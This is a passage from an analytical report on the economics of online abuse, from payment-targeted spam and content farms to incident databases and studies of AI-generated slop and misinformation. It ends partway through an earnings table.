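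Moving was still expensive. Banks commonly held back 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for three to six months, and a programme that lost its account could also lose this money, often more than $1 million.

The strongest evidence comes from the timing of events in the software trade. Slides by Savage (2013), a co-author of all three studies, date the start of Microsoft's complaints to November 2011. On 20 November one programme told its advertisers that its bank had suddenly frozen its accounts, and two days later another closed while it looked for a new way to take payments. The tools for sending spam and copying software had not changed, but in January a leading affiliate wrote that the sun was setting on the trade.

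The complaints were not the only cause, because a Latvian bank that several sellers used also collapsed that month for unrelated reasons. But the sellers had trouble replacing their other banks too, which McCoy and colleagues attribute to the campaign's persistence in going after each new account. Two programmes survived by dropping the complaining company's products and continuing to sell pirated copies of other companies' products.

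The pharmacies found more ways around the pressure. Some began to demand identity documents to keep out test buyers, but this also drove away real customers. One affiliate said that only about 10% of his orders were going through. Others disguised their sales as cosmetics or groceries. At the start of the study, close to 90% of pharmacy payments were labelled correctly, but in its last two months about 70% were labelled falsely. One programme that sold software took payments through the account of a Spanish car-rental agency.

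These evasions became more organized. In a later talk, *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, McCoy described payment companies that built systems to recognize test purchases and shared blacklists of suspected investigators. The card networks also didn't always use their power to cut off merchants. BuzzFeed News' *Two-Card Monte* found that Visa and Mastercard kept serving MOBE, a company that sold business coaching, after six banks had flagged it for hundreds of allegedly fraudulent transactions. MOBE was not a spam business, but its case shows that targeting a weak point in the payment system works only if somebody keeps doing it.

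It is less clear whether closing accounts reduced total spam. Spam's share of email fell to historic lows around this time, but Krebs on Security noted in June 2012 that it had been rising again since April. Several botnets had also shut down in those years, so the fall can't be credited to the banks alone.

### Profit centres, support centres and cash-out

By 2015 researchers had studied enough of these businesses to describe how they fitted together. In *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, Thomas, Huang and colleagues divided the criminal economy into profit centres, support centres and cash-out. Profit centres, such as selling fake medicines or stealing from bank accounts, take money from victims. Support centres, also called cost centres, sell criminals what they need, such as infected computers, fake accounts and people who solve the puzzles that websites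 use to keep out bots.

Support centres have no income of their own in the long run. If the profit centres stopped paying, nobody would need the fake accounts. But Thomas and colleagues found that researchers knew far more about support centres, because most efforts to fight abuse had concentrated on them. Of the eleven revenue estimates in their survey, seven came from law enforcement, and the methods behind those seven were unknown. Forecasting abuse from rewards involves the same difficulty, since the prices of criminal tools are easier to find than criminals' earnings.

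The survey also shows that closing one cash-out can leave room for a more harmful business that uses a different one. Sellers of fake antivirus programs told people that their computers were infected and charged $60–80 to fix the imaginary problem. Some of the largest sellers took in more than $130 million between 2008 and 2010. The trade stopped abruptly in 2011, after banks, police and researchers froze its payments and dismantled a botnet that distributed the software. Ransomware then became the main way of extracting money from the owners of infected computers. CryptoLocker, an early version, demanded Bitcoin or prepaid vouchers, neither of which depended on a merchant account. The survey doesn't establish that the same people switched from one trade to the other.

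Attacks on the support centres had shorter-lived effects. In 2008, other networks cut off McColo, a company that hosted the control servers of several large botnets. Spam fell by over 35%, but the spammers moved their servers elsewhere over the next five months. The operators of another botnet, MegaD, took a month to restore it after a takedown.

### Articles written for advertising money

Content farms needed only visitors, because advertisers paid for those, whereas spammers needed somebody to buy something. Around 2010 the best-known farms got their visitors through search engines. Demand Media, the American company behind the how-to site eHow, commissioned huge numbers of cheap articles, choosing subjects by what people searched for and how much advertisers would pay to appear beside the answers. Similar writing was also cheap elsewhere. According to Thomas and colleagues, freelancers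 charged $2–4 for an English article of 250–500 words, and a Chinese blog post cost about 25 cents.

On 24 February 2011 Google changed its ranking system to push low-quality sites down its search results, a change later known as Panda. In its announcement, *Finding more high-quality sites in search*, Google said the change noticeably affected 11.8% of searches. Google had recently released a browser extension that let people block sites they disliked. It hadn't used the blocking data to design the change, but the change affected 84% of the few dozen most-blocked sites.

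The change reduced the number of visitors, and so the expected income from an article, without making articles more expensive to write or reducing what an advertiser paid for each visitor. This makes it a useful precedent for controlling a content farm by limiting its distribution rather than its payments. But Google's figures cover only search results and don't show how many articles the farms stopped producing.

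By 2016 a similar business had grown up around Facebook. *Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election* (Allcott and Gentzkow, 2017) describes more than 100 fake-news sites run by teenagers in Veles, a small town in what is now North Macedonia. Facebook users shared the stories, readers clicked through to the sites, and advertising networks paid for the views. The teenagers produced stories in favour of both Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton and earned tens of thousands of dollars.

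They chose stories their audience would share. Some of them told BuzzFeed News reporters Craig Silverman and Lawrence Alexander that they had tried left-wing material, but nothing spread on Facebook as well as stories for Trump's supporters. Allcott and Gentzkow found a similar imbalance among false election stories from all sources. They counted 115 false stories favouring Trump, with 30 million shares, and 41 favouring Clinton, with 7.6 million. Their list includes only stories that fact-checkers had caught, and it can't be used to separate producers who wanted money from those who wanted Trump to win.

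A forecaster probably could not have predicted from advertising rates alone that so many of the writers would live in Veles, or when they would start. Automated advertising had existed for more than a decade, but the 2016 election gave millions of people a new reason to share political stories.

### What carries over to generative AI

Generative AI makes content cheaper, but content was a trivial part of the cost of spam because one text could be used in millions of emails. If a spammer had paid $4 for the text of the Storm campaign and $27,800 for delivery, getting the text for free would have saved about one seven-thousandth of the total.

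Better writing could help more than cheaper writing if it persuaded more people to buy. But even the 4.5-fold rise in response that Herley allowed for personalized emails would have raised the Storm campaign's break-even price for delivery to only about $18 per million, well below $80. On these numbers, AI would increase the profits of spammers who already had cheap delivery, without making spam profitable for those who had to buy delivery.

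A content farm has the opposite cost structure, because every page needs its own text. If advertisers pay $5 per thousand views, an article that costs $3 to write needs 600 views to break even, while one that costs a cent needs two. Cheaper writing matters less to operators who were already stealing their material. The operators of the Veles sites copied much of what they published from American websites, and copying was almost free even before language models.

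The pages still need readers, and email would bring too few to earn much from advertising. At $5 per thousand views, the 10,522 visits to the Storm pharmacy site would have earned about $53. Search engines and social media feeds can bring far more readers without charging for delivery, so an abuser's income depends heavily on how they rank material. Google's change in 2011 reduced what content farms could earn, and a platform today can similarly reduce what producers of AI slop earn by no longer recommending it.

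The payment evidence applies less directly to AI slop. A spammer's money came from customers through a bank that could be on another continent, and investigators had to buy something to identify the bank. A platform that pays people for views already knows which accounts it is paying, so it can stop a payout without a foreign bank's cooperation or test purchases that a seller might learn to recognize. A change in payment rules should therefore affect AI slop faster and more clearly than the complaints affected pharmacies, at least on the platform that makes the change.

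Advertising networks had already paid some abusers directly through click fraud, in which a criminal signs up with a network as a website owner and then sends fake clicks to the advertisements. Thomas and colleagues cite an estimate that the ZeroAccess botnet, with 1.9 million infected computers, earned $100,000 a day from click fraud. They also describe an experiment in which researchers placed dummy advertisements with several networks and found that 22% of the clicks were fake. The networks failed to catch between 10% and 25% of the fake clicks. Click fraud is a closer precedent than spam for the fake streams of AI-generated songs, and it suggests that a company can pay for fraud even when it knows exactly whom it is paying.

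## What collections of misuse incidents show about motive and timing

Researchers who studied spam could order the advertised pills and later read the sellers' leaked financial records. Few such records exist for the misuse of generative AI. The nearest substitutes are collections of incidents, which researchers assemble from news reports, crowd-sourced fact-checks and the user accounts that AI companies ban. These collections show which motives are most common among the incidents people noticed. Where the dates are reliable, researchers can also compare them with the release dates of new tools.

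### Motives in early news reports

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 191 cases that the media reported between January 2023 and March 2024. The researchers found the cases with a tool that monitors social media, blogs and news sites, and by searching for terms such as "deepfake" and "misuse". Two of them read each report separately, listed the tactics it described, such as impersonating a real person or fabricating evidence, and settled disagreements by discussion. Where the report allowed, they also assigned the case one main goal, a judgement they call an "educated guess".

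The published breakdown by goal counts tactics rather than cases, and one case can involve several tactics. For example, a content farm that invented news stories and mass-produced them would count twice. The percentages below therefore only approximate the shares of incidents.

| Goal | Tactics counted | Share of all | Share without research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion manipulation | 66 | 26.5% | 31.1% |
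| Monetization and profit | 51 | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| Scam and fraud | 45 | 18.1% | 21.2% |
| Research demonstrations | 37 | 14.9% | – |
| Harassment | 16 | 6.4% | 7.5% |
| Reach | 9 | 3.6% | 4.2% |
| Other or unclear | 25 | 10.0% | 11.8% |

Opinion manipulation was the largest single goal, but profit and fraud, both ways of making money, together account for 38.6%. A researcher who exposes a weakness in a chatbot isn't abusing it, so it makes sense to exclude the research demonstrations, which raises the combined share of profit and fraud to 45.3%.

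Some categories mix financial and other motives. "Reach" covers bogus news articles meant to raise a website's search ranking, which is probably about money, but also activists who recreated the voices of shooting victims to argue for gun control. Counting the whole category as financially motivated would bring the money share to 49.5%. Opinion manipulation includes faking popular enthusiasm for a product, and profit includes using AI to write fake legal filings to save work. Money was probably behind about half of the reported misuse, which is too little to support a theory that it explains nearly all misuse.

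News coverage may also distort the shares. Marchal and colleagues warn that journalists favour sensational incidents. Journalists are more likely to report a fake recording of a party leader than another junk article on a content farm, so the collection may understate the share of misuse for profit.

### Easy functions and rare attacks

Nearly nine in ten of the cases used ordinary functions of AI systems, such as copying a voice, making a picture or writing text. Most needed very little technical skill. The remaining cases were attacks on the AI systems themselves, for example to remove a model's restrictions or extract its training data.

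Of the 30 tactics in this group, 28 were demonstrations by researchers testing for weaknesses. The other two were a tool that corrupts training data to protect artists' work from scraping, and a chatbot without the usual restrictions. A forecaster who listed threats from the research papers of 2023 would have included many attacks that hardly anybody was reported to have used. This fits the prediction that feasible abuse stays rare when it isn't profitable. But secret attacks seldom reach the news, and companies may not disclose the ones they discover, so the real number of tactics used outside research was probably higher than two.

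The same function often served different motives. Impersonation appeared 22 times in fraud and 20 times in opinion manipulation. A forecaster could have anticipated both uses from an evaluation of voice cloning, but not which would be more common. Mass production of content was more closely tied to money, appearing 14 times for profit, 7 times in fraud and 5 times in opinion manipulation. A content farm earns little from each item, so it needs volume more than a propagandist does.

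What counts as an easy function has since changed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some individuals ran multi-victim hacking campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. But the only misuse involving Anthropic's most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes, was one case of distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a rival model. Anthropic credits the safeguards on those models for the absence of hacking cases. The abusers may also have found that cheaper models were good enough, and the cases don't provide enough evidence to distinguish between these explanations.

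### Incident databases in 2025 and 2026

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of harms and near-harms from AI, which its editors compile from news reports and submissions. The news site Cybernews counted 346 incidents for 2025, according to TechRound. Of these, 132 (38%) involved fraud, and 107 of the fraud cases used deepfakes. In *AI Incident Roundup*, the database's regular summary of new entries, Atherton (2026) called deepfake fraud "a default business model".

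| Theme | Added February–April 2026 | Added May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and consumer fraud | 22 | 27 |
| Political influence and misinformation | 16 | 25 |
| Synthetic sexual abuse | 11 | 12 |
| Everything else, including accidents | 60 | 84 |
| Total | 109 | 148 |

Scams were the largest theme in both periods, but they made up only 20% and then 18% of the entries, about half their share in Cybernews' count. The 2026 entries also include accidents such as robotaxi crashes and court filings with invented citations, which lower fraud's share even if the amount of fraud stays the same. Among the three themes in the table that consist mostly of deliberate misuse, scams made up 45% and then 42%.

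That is close to the money share in Marchal and colleagues' collection, but the agreement is partly coincidental. Their money categories include content farms, while the database's summaries have no separate theme for them. Some of the AI-made political content in the database may also have been made for money. One entry concerns Facebook pages run from Bangladesh that posted AI images opposing data centres. The people running the pages could have been working for a client, pursuing a cause or trying to attract viewers, and Atherton files the case under political influence because of its subject.

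The editors' choices can change the totals considerably. Atherton noticed reports of fake videos around an election in Kosovo and searched the local press for earlier cases. As a result, 14 of the 25 political entries added between May and July concern Kosovo. Without those entries, the database would have gained 26 scams and 11 political incidents, rather than 26 and 25. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

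The dates on which entries appear do not show when the misuse happened either. The batch from early 2026 includes Croatian scam videos from 2023 and 2024, which Atherton found while searching the Balkan press. Between the end of July and mid-November 2026, the latest entry number rose from 1618 to at least 1828, faster than in the preceding months. That could reflect more harm, more reporting or more work by the editors.

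Other trackers have the same difficulties. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to sort the database's entries. In one version, 329 of the 426 incidents involving malicious actors, or 77%, fell under "fraud, scams and targeted manipulation". This category combines theft with persuasion, so its size doesn't show how much misuse is motivated by money. The repository reports that its classifier agrees with human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but more accurate sorting within the same categories would not separate the two motives.

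The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, had collected about 17,600 "incidents and hazards" from the news by September 2026. At least one entry is a speech rather than an incident, in which China's minister of state security warned about AI threats. The OECD notes that incidents have become a smaller share of AI news, although they seem to receive more attention. A rising total may therefore show only that journalists are writing more about AI.

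### What AI companies find on their own services

AI companies can see requests that never reach the news, and their threat reports contain a different mix of motives from the incident databases. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes seven operations: two scams, four covert influence operations, and one in which users who were probably in China sought information about Americans. Anthropic's cases range from fake dating apps to espionage and state propaganda.

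These proportions are weak evidence of how common each motive is. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. In May 2026, Google's threat researchers likewise highlighted the first criminal zero-day exploit they believed AI had helped develop. A scammer who only uses AI to translate a message is much less likely to appear in such reports.

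The reports are more useful on how abusers work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) observed that abusers were adding AI to their existing methods rather than building new ones around it. The 2026 report found that AI-generated content did not by itself decide whether an operation succeeded. Some social media posts received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI thinks the main reason for the difference was the popularity of the accounts that posted them. The operators of one scam seem to have reached people mainly through targeted advertising. Delivery was also the costly part of the Storm spam campaign.

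In November 2025 Anthropic described how a suspected state-sponsored group used AI to carry out attacks with little human involvement. By September 2026 it had found the same method among every class of attacker it investigated, including criminals seeking money and people with political aims. These groups have different motives, so a change in the profits from cybercrime can't easily explain why they all adopted the method within a year. The spread of tools that anyone could download is a better explanation.

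Each company sees only some of the misuse. OpenAI reports that abusers increasingly use several companies' models, and a person who runs a model on their own computer leaves no record with any company. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but these included only accounts that its software and investigators had detected. Even when a company reads a criminal's messages, it may not learn how much money the crime made. OpenAI based the estimates for its scam cases on what the scammers typed, and it could not verify them.

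### Real pictures with false captions

X, formerly Twitter, lets users write Community Notes on posts they consider misleading. Other users rate the notes, and X displays a note once people with differing political views find it helpful. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) used notes from January 2021 to January 2026 to build CONVEX, a dataset of 66,135 pairs of notes and posts about images and 86,131 about videos.

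The researchers sorted the posts using keyword lists and an AI model that could process both the note and the picture. They checked 600 by hand and agreed with 87–95% of the labels, depending on the category. Most of the misleading posts (60.2% of the image set and 75.6% of the video set) used authentic material with a false description, such as an old photograph presented as news. AI-generated material made up 16.3% of the images and 12.8% of the videos. Most of the rest was edited authentic material.

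People who want to mislead others therefore mostly choose the easiest method. Reusing a real photograph takes almost no effort, and the result looks authentic because the photograph is real. The figures for editing are consistent with this. Edited images made up 23.3% of the image set, more than AI-generated images, but edited videos made up only 9.3% of the video set, less than AI-generated videos. Altering a photograph is usually easier than altering a video, so AI is more useful to someone who needs a fake video.

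This supports the cost side of the break-even calculation but doesn't provide evidence about the reward, because a propagandist benefits from a free picture as much as a content farm does, and a Community Note seldom shows who was paid. The overall shares also include years before good image generators were widely available, so they understate how common AI-made material had become by 2025. Even so, miscaptioned material was the largest category in every month for which the researchers published figures.

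### Surges after new generators

The number of AI-generated images in the dataset rose from 1,524 for 2023 to 3,822 for 2024 and 5,520 for 2025, although the 2023 figure is low partly because X introduced notes on media that year. Chrysidis and colleagues found that surges often coincided with the release of new generators. Notes about AI images increased when OpenAI made its DALL-E 3 image generator public in August 2024 and when it added GPT-4o image generation to its free service in April 2025. Notes about AI videos jumped after the releases of Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3.1.

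This suggests that capability drives the timing of misuse. Rewards alone could explain the surges only if payments happened to rise several times, each time near the release of a new tool. But the important change seems to have been public access rather than the invention itself. OpenAI published a paper about DALL-E 3 in October 2023, ten months before the surge that Chrysidis and colleagues connect with it. The economic model predicts such a delay because most people can use a tool only once it is cheap and easy to get.

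The evidence is still weak because the researchers compared dates on a chart without testing whether the releases caused the surges. Companies release new generators so often that almost any surge will fall close to a release, and elections or wars can also produce a wave of fakes. The people who write the notes may have changed their behaviour too. Many now cite answers from Grok, X's own chatbot, or from ChatGPT as evidence that a picture is fake, which makes such notes easier to write. A widely publicized new generator may also make them more suspicious.

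AI-generated images may also be getting harder to recognize, which would hide some of the growth. The researchers tested six automated detectors on the images, and all of them did worse on the more recent AI-generated ones. One detector, RINE, caught 75% of those from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025. If people are having similar trouble, the notes miss a growing share of AI-generated material, and the real increase was larger than the recorded one.

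TIME reported in January 2026 that news-based incident reports of AI-generated misinformation had fallen in 2025, while the number of AI images in CONVEX rose by 44% that year. Journalists may have lost interest in fakes as they became ordinary, or they may have had fewer to cover after the 2024 elections. In either case, a forecaster who used only news reports would have got the direction of change on X wrong.

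### Who posts AI-made misinformation

Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, examined the accounts behind such posts. Among 82,076 posts on X from January 2023 to January 2025 that had received a helpful Community Note, they used a language model to identify from the notes 6,024 posts (7.3%) containing AI-generated content. The share is lower than in CONVEX largely because the study includes posts without pictures and ends a year earlier.

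| | AI-generated | Other misleading posts |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of followers | 596,041 | 881,884 |
| Average age of account | 6.9 years | 8.3 years |
| Posts in the dataset per author | 1.44 | 2.43 |
| About entertainment | 18.7% | 9.9% |
| About politics | 38.8% | 46.9% |
| Low believability | 76.8% | 61.5% |

The AI-generated posts came from smaller and newer accounts than the other posts did, though these accounts still averaged almost 600,000 followers. More of the AI-generated posts were about entertainment, and the same language model rated more of them as hard to believe. This is roughly what one would expect from people who want views and don't much care whether they convince anyone. But the people who posted them were also somewhat more Republican, judging by the public figures they followed, and may have had political reasons for posting. The study has no information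 about what any of them earned.

On average, the AI-generated posts received 40% more views and 48% more likes than the others. After Drolsbach and colleagues accounted for subject, media type, account size and other factors, the AI-generated posts had 12% more views, 19% more likes and 16% more reposts. For somebody paid by the view, 12% is a modest gain. Making ten posts in the time one used to take could be worth much more, provided people see them.

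Many AI-generated posts probably find almost no audience, like much of the AI music on Deezer. Drolsbach and colleagues could study only posts that somebody had seen and thought worth correcting, and CONVEX has the same limitation. In CONVEX, AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common among the most popular 1% of posts as in the whole image set. The studies of X therefore show that AI-generated misinformation does well among posts that attract attention, but they can't show that using AI makes a post more likely to attract attention.

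### Small incidents and large losses

An incident count gives every case the same weight. Atherton's list of scams for May to July 2026 has one entry for a $13,000 extortion that used an imitation of a daughter's voice, and one for a software platform used by scam networks with $75 million in proceeds. The MIT tracker rates severity so users can filter out minor cases, but its ratings are based on the same news reports and can't include unreported losses.

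Complaints to the police give a better idea of the scale of AI fraud. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) cites FBI figures for 2025 that include about 4,400 investment fraud complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $632 million. Cybernews found 132 cases of AI fraud of every kind in the AI Incident Database for the same year. The database therefore contains at most a few percent of the AI fraud that victims report to the authorities.

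Collections based on the news probably miss fewer political fakes than frauds, because political fakes are public by design and fact-checkers look for them. A victim of fraud may tell nobody, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* names embarrassment as one of the reasons. If fraud goes unreported more often than political deception, these collections understate how much misuse is motivated by money.

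The FBI's figures are also incomplete, because victims can mention AI only if they recognize or suspect it. The figures can't yet show when AI fraud began to grow quickly, because the FBI's report for 2025 was the first with a section on AI.

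## Studies of content farms paid by platforms and advertisers

Incident collections seldom record whether anyone earned money from an AI-generated post. Researchers who study content farms start from the accounts and websites that publish the posts, so they can count posts, measure engagement and see where links lead, but they can rarely see the income. Most earnings figures come from the people who run the farms or from estimates that multiply views by an assumed rate.

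### AI images on Facebook

In *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth*, DiResta and Goldstein (2024) examined 120 Facebook Pages that had each posted at least 50 unlabelled AI-generated images.

Many of the Pages copied one another's captions, so the researchers found more Pages by searching for phrases such as "Made it with my own hands". They also checked Pages that shared the same posts or ran the same groups, and took leads from Facebook users who collect examples of AI images. After several days, Facebook began recommending AI images from Pages the researchers did not follow, which gave them further leads. To confirm that a Page used AI, they looked for errors such as a third hand, and for dozens of pictures in the same style.

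Common subjects included houses and cabins (at least 43 Pages), children (25), wood carvings (17) and Jesus (10). A picture of Jesus as a crab, captioned "Made it with my own hands!", drew a total of 209,000 reactions, comments and shares. The median Page had 71,000 followers. One AI-generated picture of a kitchen got 40 million views, which put it among the 20 most viewed posts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2023.

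DiResta and Goldstein sorted the Pages by behaviour. Spam Pages posted low-quality material in bulk and either lured people to outside websites or had gained followers in suspicious ways. They often put a link in the first comment under a picture, and some links led to ad-filled pages whose articles also seemed to be AI-generated. Scam Pages sold products that did not exist, gave false information about who ran them, or had been stolen from their owners. The "other creators" also posted AI images in bulk without disclosing that they were AI-generated, but the researchers found no clear evidence that these creators were manipulating anyone.

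Spammers probably earned money from advertising and scammers took it from victims. The researchers did not interview anyone who ran a Page, so it remained unclear whether or how the other creators earned money. Their search also favoured Pages that copied captions or worked in clusters, which people posting for fun are less likely to do. The study therefore can't show what share of the AI images on Facebook came from people who wanted money.

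The operators had free pictures but still needed an audience, and some of them stole one. A touring rock band's Page had about 9,400 followers until late December 2023, when its name changed to "Life Nature" and AI images began to appear. It gained more than 300,000 followers in a week. The band's booking agent said somebody had hacked it. Of the 120 Pages, 46 had changed their names, often from names about an entirely different subject.

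Facebook also gave Pages an audience by recommending their posts to users who did not follow them. Such posts rose from 8% of views in the Facebook feed in mid-2021 to 24% in the third quarter of 2023. Pages paid nothing for this distribution, whereas email spammers had to pay for delivery. Several older Pages had switched from posting links to posting AI pictures, and DiResta and Goldstein suspect that the operators thought Facebook ranked pictures higher.

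They also argue that spammers and scammers take up new technology early because they can profit from a new trick before platforms learn to stop it. Their main precedent is the fake-news sites that teenagers ran in Veles. If they are right, a forecaster should expect the first large-scale abuse of a new tool to be commercial, and could treat it as a warning of what propagandists will do later.

### What Facebook paid for the images

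Some of the other creators may have been working for payments from Facebook. *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From*, an investigation by Jason Koebler of 404 Media, found that Facebook was paying people in India, Vietnam and the Philippines for AI-generated spam. Gizmodo's *Facebook's Twisted Incentives Created Its AI Slop Era*, which summarizes the investigation, reports that accounts that posted consistently could be invited to a bonus programme that paid for popular posts. Some posts earned a few cents and others hundreds of dollars, so people posted dozens of images a day, sometimes through several accounts. On a podcast, one of them showed an earnings page that listed $431 for a picture of a train made of leaves, which the interviewer said was more than many people made in a month.

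The lessons these people took provide the clearest evidence of motive. In a Hindi video, a YouTube teacher named Gyan Abhishek showed viewers an AI-generated picture of a starving man covered in insects and told them that Indian audiences are emotional and will share such things. He claimed that Facebook paid $100 for 1,000 likes and that a similar picture with 700 likes must have earned $100, though at that rate it would have earned $70. He also pointed out that a Page of houses shaped like roosters and giraffes drew most of its visitors from the United States, where each view brings in more money. This may help explain why so many of the Pages in DiResta and Goldstein's sample posted houses, though the researchers had no data on where the viewers lived.

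Gizmodo describes teachers selling dozens of guides on the online marketplaces Fiverr and Gumroad, and channels on the messaging app Telegram that supplied ready-made English prompts. Abhishek's channel had 136,000 subscribers, according to a note by Willison (2024) also titled *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From*, while the Page he was using as his example had 112,000 followers. People who teach a business profit from making it look lucrative, so the sums they quote are probably too high. Herley and Florêncio described the same pattern in phishing, where stories of easy money kept attracting beginners. Shared prompts would also explain why DiResta and Goldstein found identical pictures on Pages with no visible connection.

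Meta told 404 Media that it encourages creators to use AI for high-quality content and acts against those who use inauthentic engagement to attract traffic. Its rules allowed AI images, and Gizmodo argues that Meta also gained from the engagement those images produced.

### AI-written news sites

Websites can earn money from advertisements without joining any platform's bonus programme. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, counts sites that publish a substantial amount of AI-generated material, look like ordinary news outlets and do not disclose their use of AI. NewsGuard (2023) listed 150 such sites in June 2023. By March 2026, NewsGuard (2026) had found 3,006 and put the growth at 300–500 sites a month. *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) gives the newest count, 3,749 in July 2026.

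These totals depend on the definition and the search. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, the NewsGuard tracker by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, also requires strong evidence that a site publishes without much human oversight, a condition missing from the company's March announcement. NewsGuard had by then begun using automated detection software, which would have raised the count even if no new sites had opened. Jean-Marc Manach, who investigates site owners as well as texts, has now identified 15,000 sites in French alone, up from about 75 in May 2024.

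Jordaan reports Manach's finding that fewer than 300 publishers, mostly individuals or tiny companies, launched more than three-quarters of the sites. About 100 of these publishers run more than 20 sites each, and some run over 10,000. One person opening a thousand new sites can therefore look like a surge.

NewsGuard attributes 358 of the 3,006 sites it tracks, about 12%, to a pro-Russian influence operation called Storm-1516. Most of the rest seem to exist to make money. MediaPost's *Study Finds AI News Sites Proliferating, Underwritten By Blue-Chip Advertisers* reports that in 2023 NewsGuard's analysts found 393 programmatic advertisements from 141 major brands on 55 AI-written sites. In October 2025 a site called News 24 invented a story that Coca-Cola had threatened to stop sponsoring the Super Bowl, which Coca-Cola doesn't sponsor. Advertisements for Expedia, AT&T and other large companies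 appeared beside the story. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells advertisers a list of such sites to avoid, but anyone who visited the page could have seen the advertisements.

The sites also sell links. A link from a news site can raise another site's position in search results. *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms* (Waugh, 2025) lists this "backlinking" as a main source of income alongside advertising. A site that sells links may need few human readers, which would help explain why one publisher would want thousands of sites.

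Some operators buy an established name instead of inventing one. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports that Brown Brothers Media bought struggling news sites, filled them with AI-generated articles, and stopped publishing in September 2026 after an investigation by the news site Futurism. Like the person who took over the band's Facebook Page, the company acquired an audience that someone else had built.

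The best measurements of readership come from France. *Mesurer l'impact des Sites Gen IA* (Krug and Manach, 2025) used a panel of 20,000 people, whose browsing the audience-research company Médiamétrie records automatically, to study 251 AI-written sites that had been among the 1,000 sites most recommended by Google Discover. In October 2025, these sites reached 15.7 million people, about a quarter of the French population. About 77% of visits came from Google. Visitors spent an average of 75 seconds a day on the AI-written sites, compared with more than 11 minutes for visitors to news sites generally.

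Those visitors opened 4.36 million pages a day. At an assumed advertising rate of $5 per thousand pages, the sites would have earned about $21,800 a day, or $8 million a year. That averages about $94,000 a year for each of the 85 publishers behind the sites, though the most popular publishers would have earned much of the total.

This estimate helps check claims of very large earnings. Manach told Jordaan that two publishers had earned more than $2 million in three months from one English-language site. At $5 per thousand page views, earning $2 million would take 400 million page views, or about 4.4 million a day, slightly more than all the measured French sites had together. The English-language audience is far larger and the rate may have been higher, so the story could be true, but such earnings must be exceptional.

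Manach has found about 1,500 AI-written sites in English, a tenth as many as in French. The English-speaking market is larger, so rewards alone would suggest more sites in English. The gap is surely due in part to his having searched hardest in French. But he also points to YouTube tutorials from 2023 and 2024 that taught French speakers how to get into Google Discover. Some publishers have since told him that the French market is overcrowded and that they are looking for other countries, as one would expect when newcomers keep arriving until the profits disappear. On this account, people wanted to build such sites because of the money in Discover, and so many of the sites started in France because the know-how had spread there.

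### Estimates of YouTube income

Kapwing, which makes video-editing software, surveyed the 100 top trending YouTube channels in every country in October 2025 for its *AI Slop Report*. Of about 15,000 channels, 278 were AI slop, and these had 63 billion views and 221 million subscribers, according to The Daily Dot's *Make it stop*. SlashGear's *Study Shows Nearly A Quarter Of YouTube Videos Fed To New Accounts* puts their combined income at an estimated $117 million a year.

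Kapwing's researchers estimated each channel's income without seeing any payments. They used the middle of the earnings range that the website Social Blade estimates from a channel's views. An Indian channel about a monkey in human situations had 2.07 billion views and an estimated income of $4.25 million, or $2.05 per thousand views. A South Korean channel in which pets defeat wild animals had 2.02 billion views and an estimated income of $4.04 million, or $2.00 per thousand. These assumed rates are almost the same, although advertising rates vary widely between countries.

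The total depends heavily on the assumed rate per thousand views. At $1, the reported rate for Pakistan, 63 billion views would bring in $63 million. At $6, the middle of the reported American range, they would bring in $378 million. Kapwing also doesn't know whether YouTube pays all of these channels. The South Korean channel's profile seems to carry an affiliate link to the online retailer Coupang, and the estimate doesn't include any commission from it.

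Among the countries the report compares, Pakistan had the most AI slop channels in its top 100, with 20. Egypt had 14, South Korea 11, the United States nine and Spain eight. These counts are at most weak evidence against the idea that slop goes where advertisers pay most, because the lists don't show where the viewers live, and a Pakistani channel can make videos for Americans. Reaching the top 100 is also probably easier in a country with fewer professional channels. A proper test would need each channel's audience by country, which only YouTube and the channel's owner can see.

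Kapwing also opened a new YouTube account and found that 104 of the first 500 short videos in its feed were AI-generated. The Daily Dot used this to claim that 20% of all YouTube videos are AI slop, but the feed of one new account can't support that claim.

Some of this material is about politics. *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, describes a coordinated network of channels with synthetic presenters and invented headlines about the war in Ukraine. One video falsely claimed that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv. The video would probably appear in an incident database as political misinformation, but DFRLab sees the network as exploiting the audience's interest in the war.

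### The earnings of one small operation

MPR News (2025) interviewed a student named Garilao who makes comic videos with ChatGPT and the video generator KlingAI. Each video takes him one or two hours. He said he makes them mostly for entertainment, but in his best month he earned $9,000, more than a year's pay in the entry-level job he expects after graduating. Earning $9,000 would take 9 million views at $1 per thousand views, or 1.5 million at $6.

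A smaller operation shows how much earnings depend on the audience. Suppose someone works 45 hours a month to make 30 videos, at an hour and a half each, spends $50 on AI tools, and gets 500,000 views in total. The table uses the advertising rates that Weedon and colleagues reported, $1 per thousand views in Pakistan and $6 in the United States, the middle of the reported range. The number of views, the cost of the tools and the two hourly wages are assumptions.

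| Where the viewers live | Monthly revenue | Profit if an hour's work is worth $5 | Profit if an hour's work is worth $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
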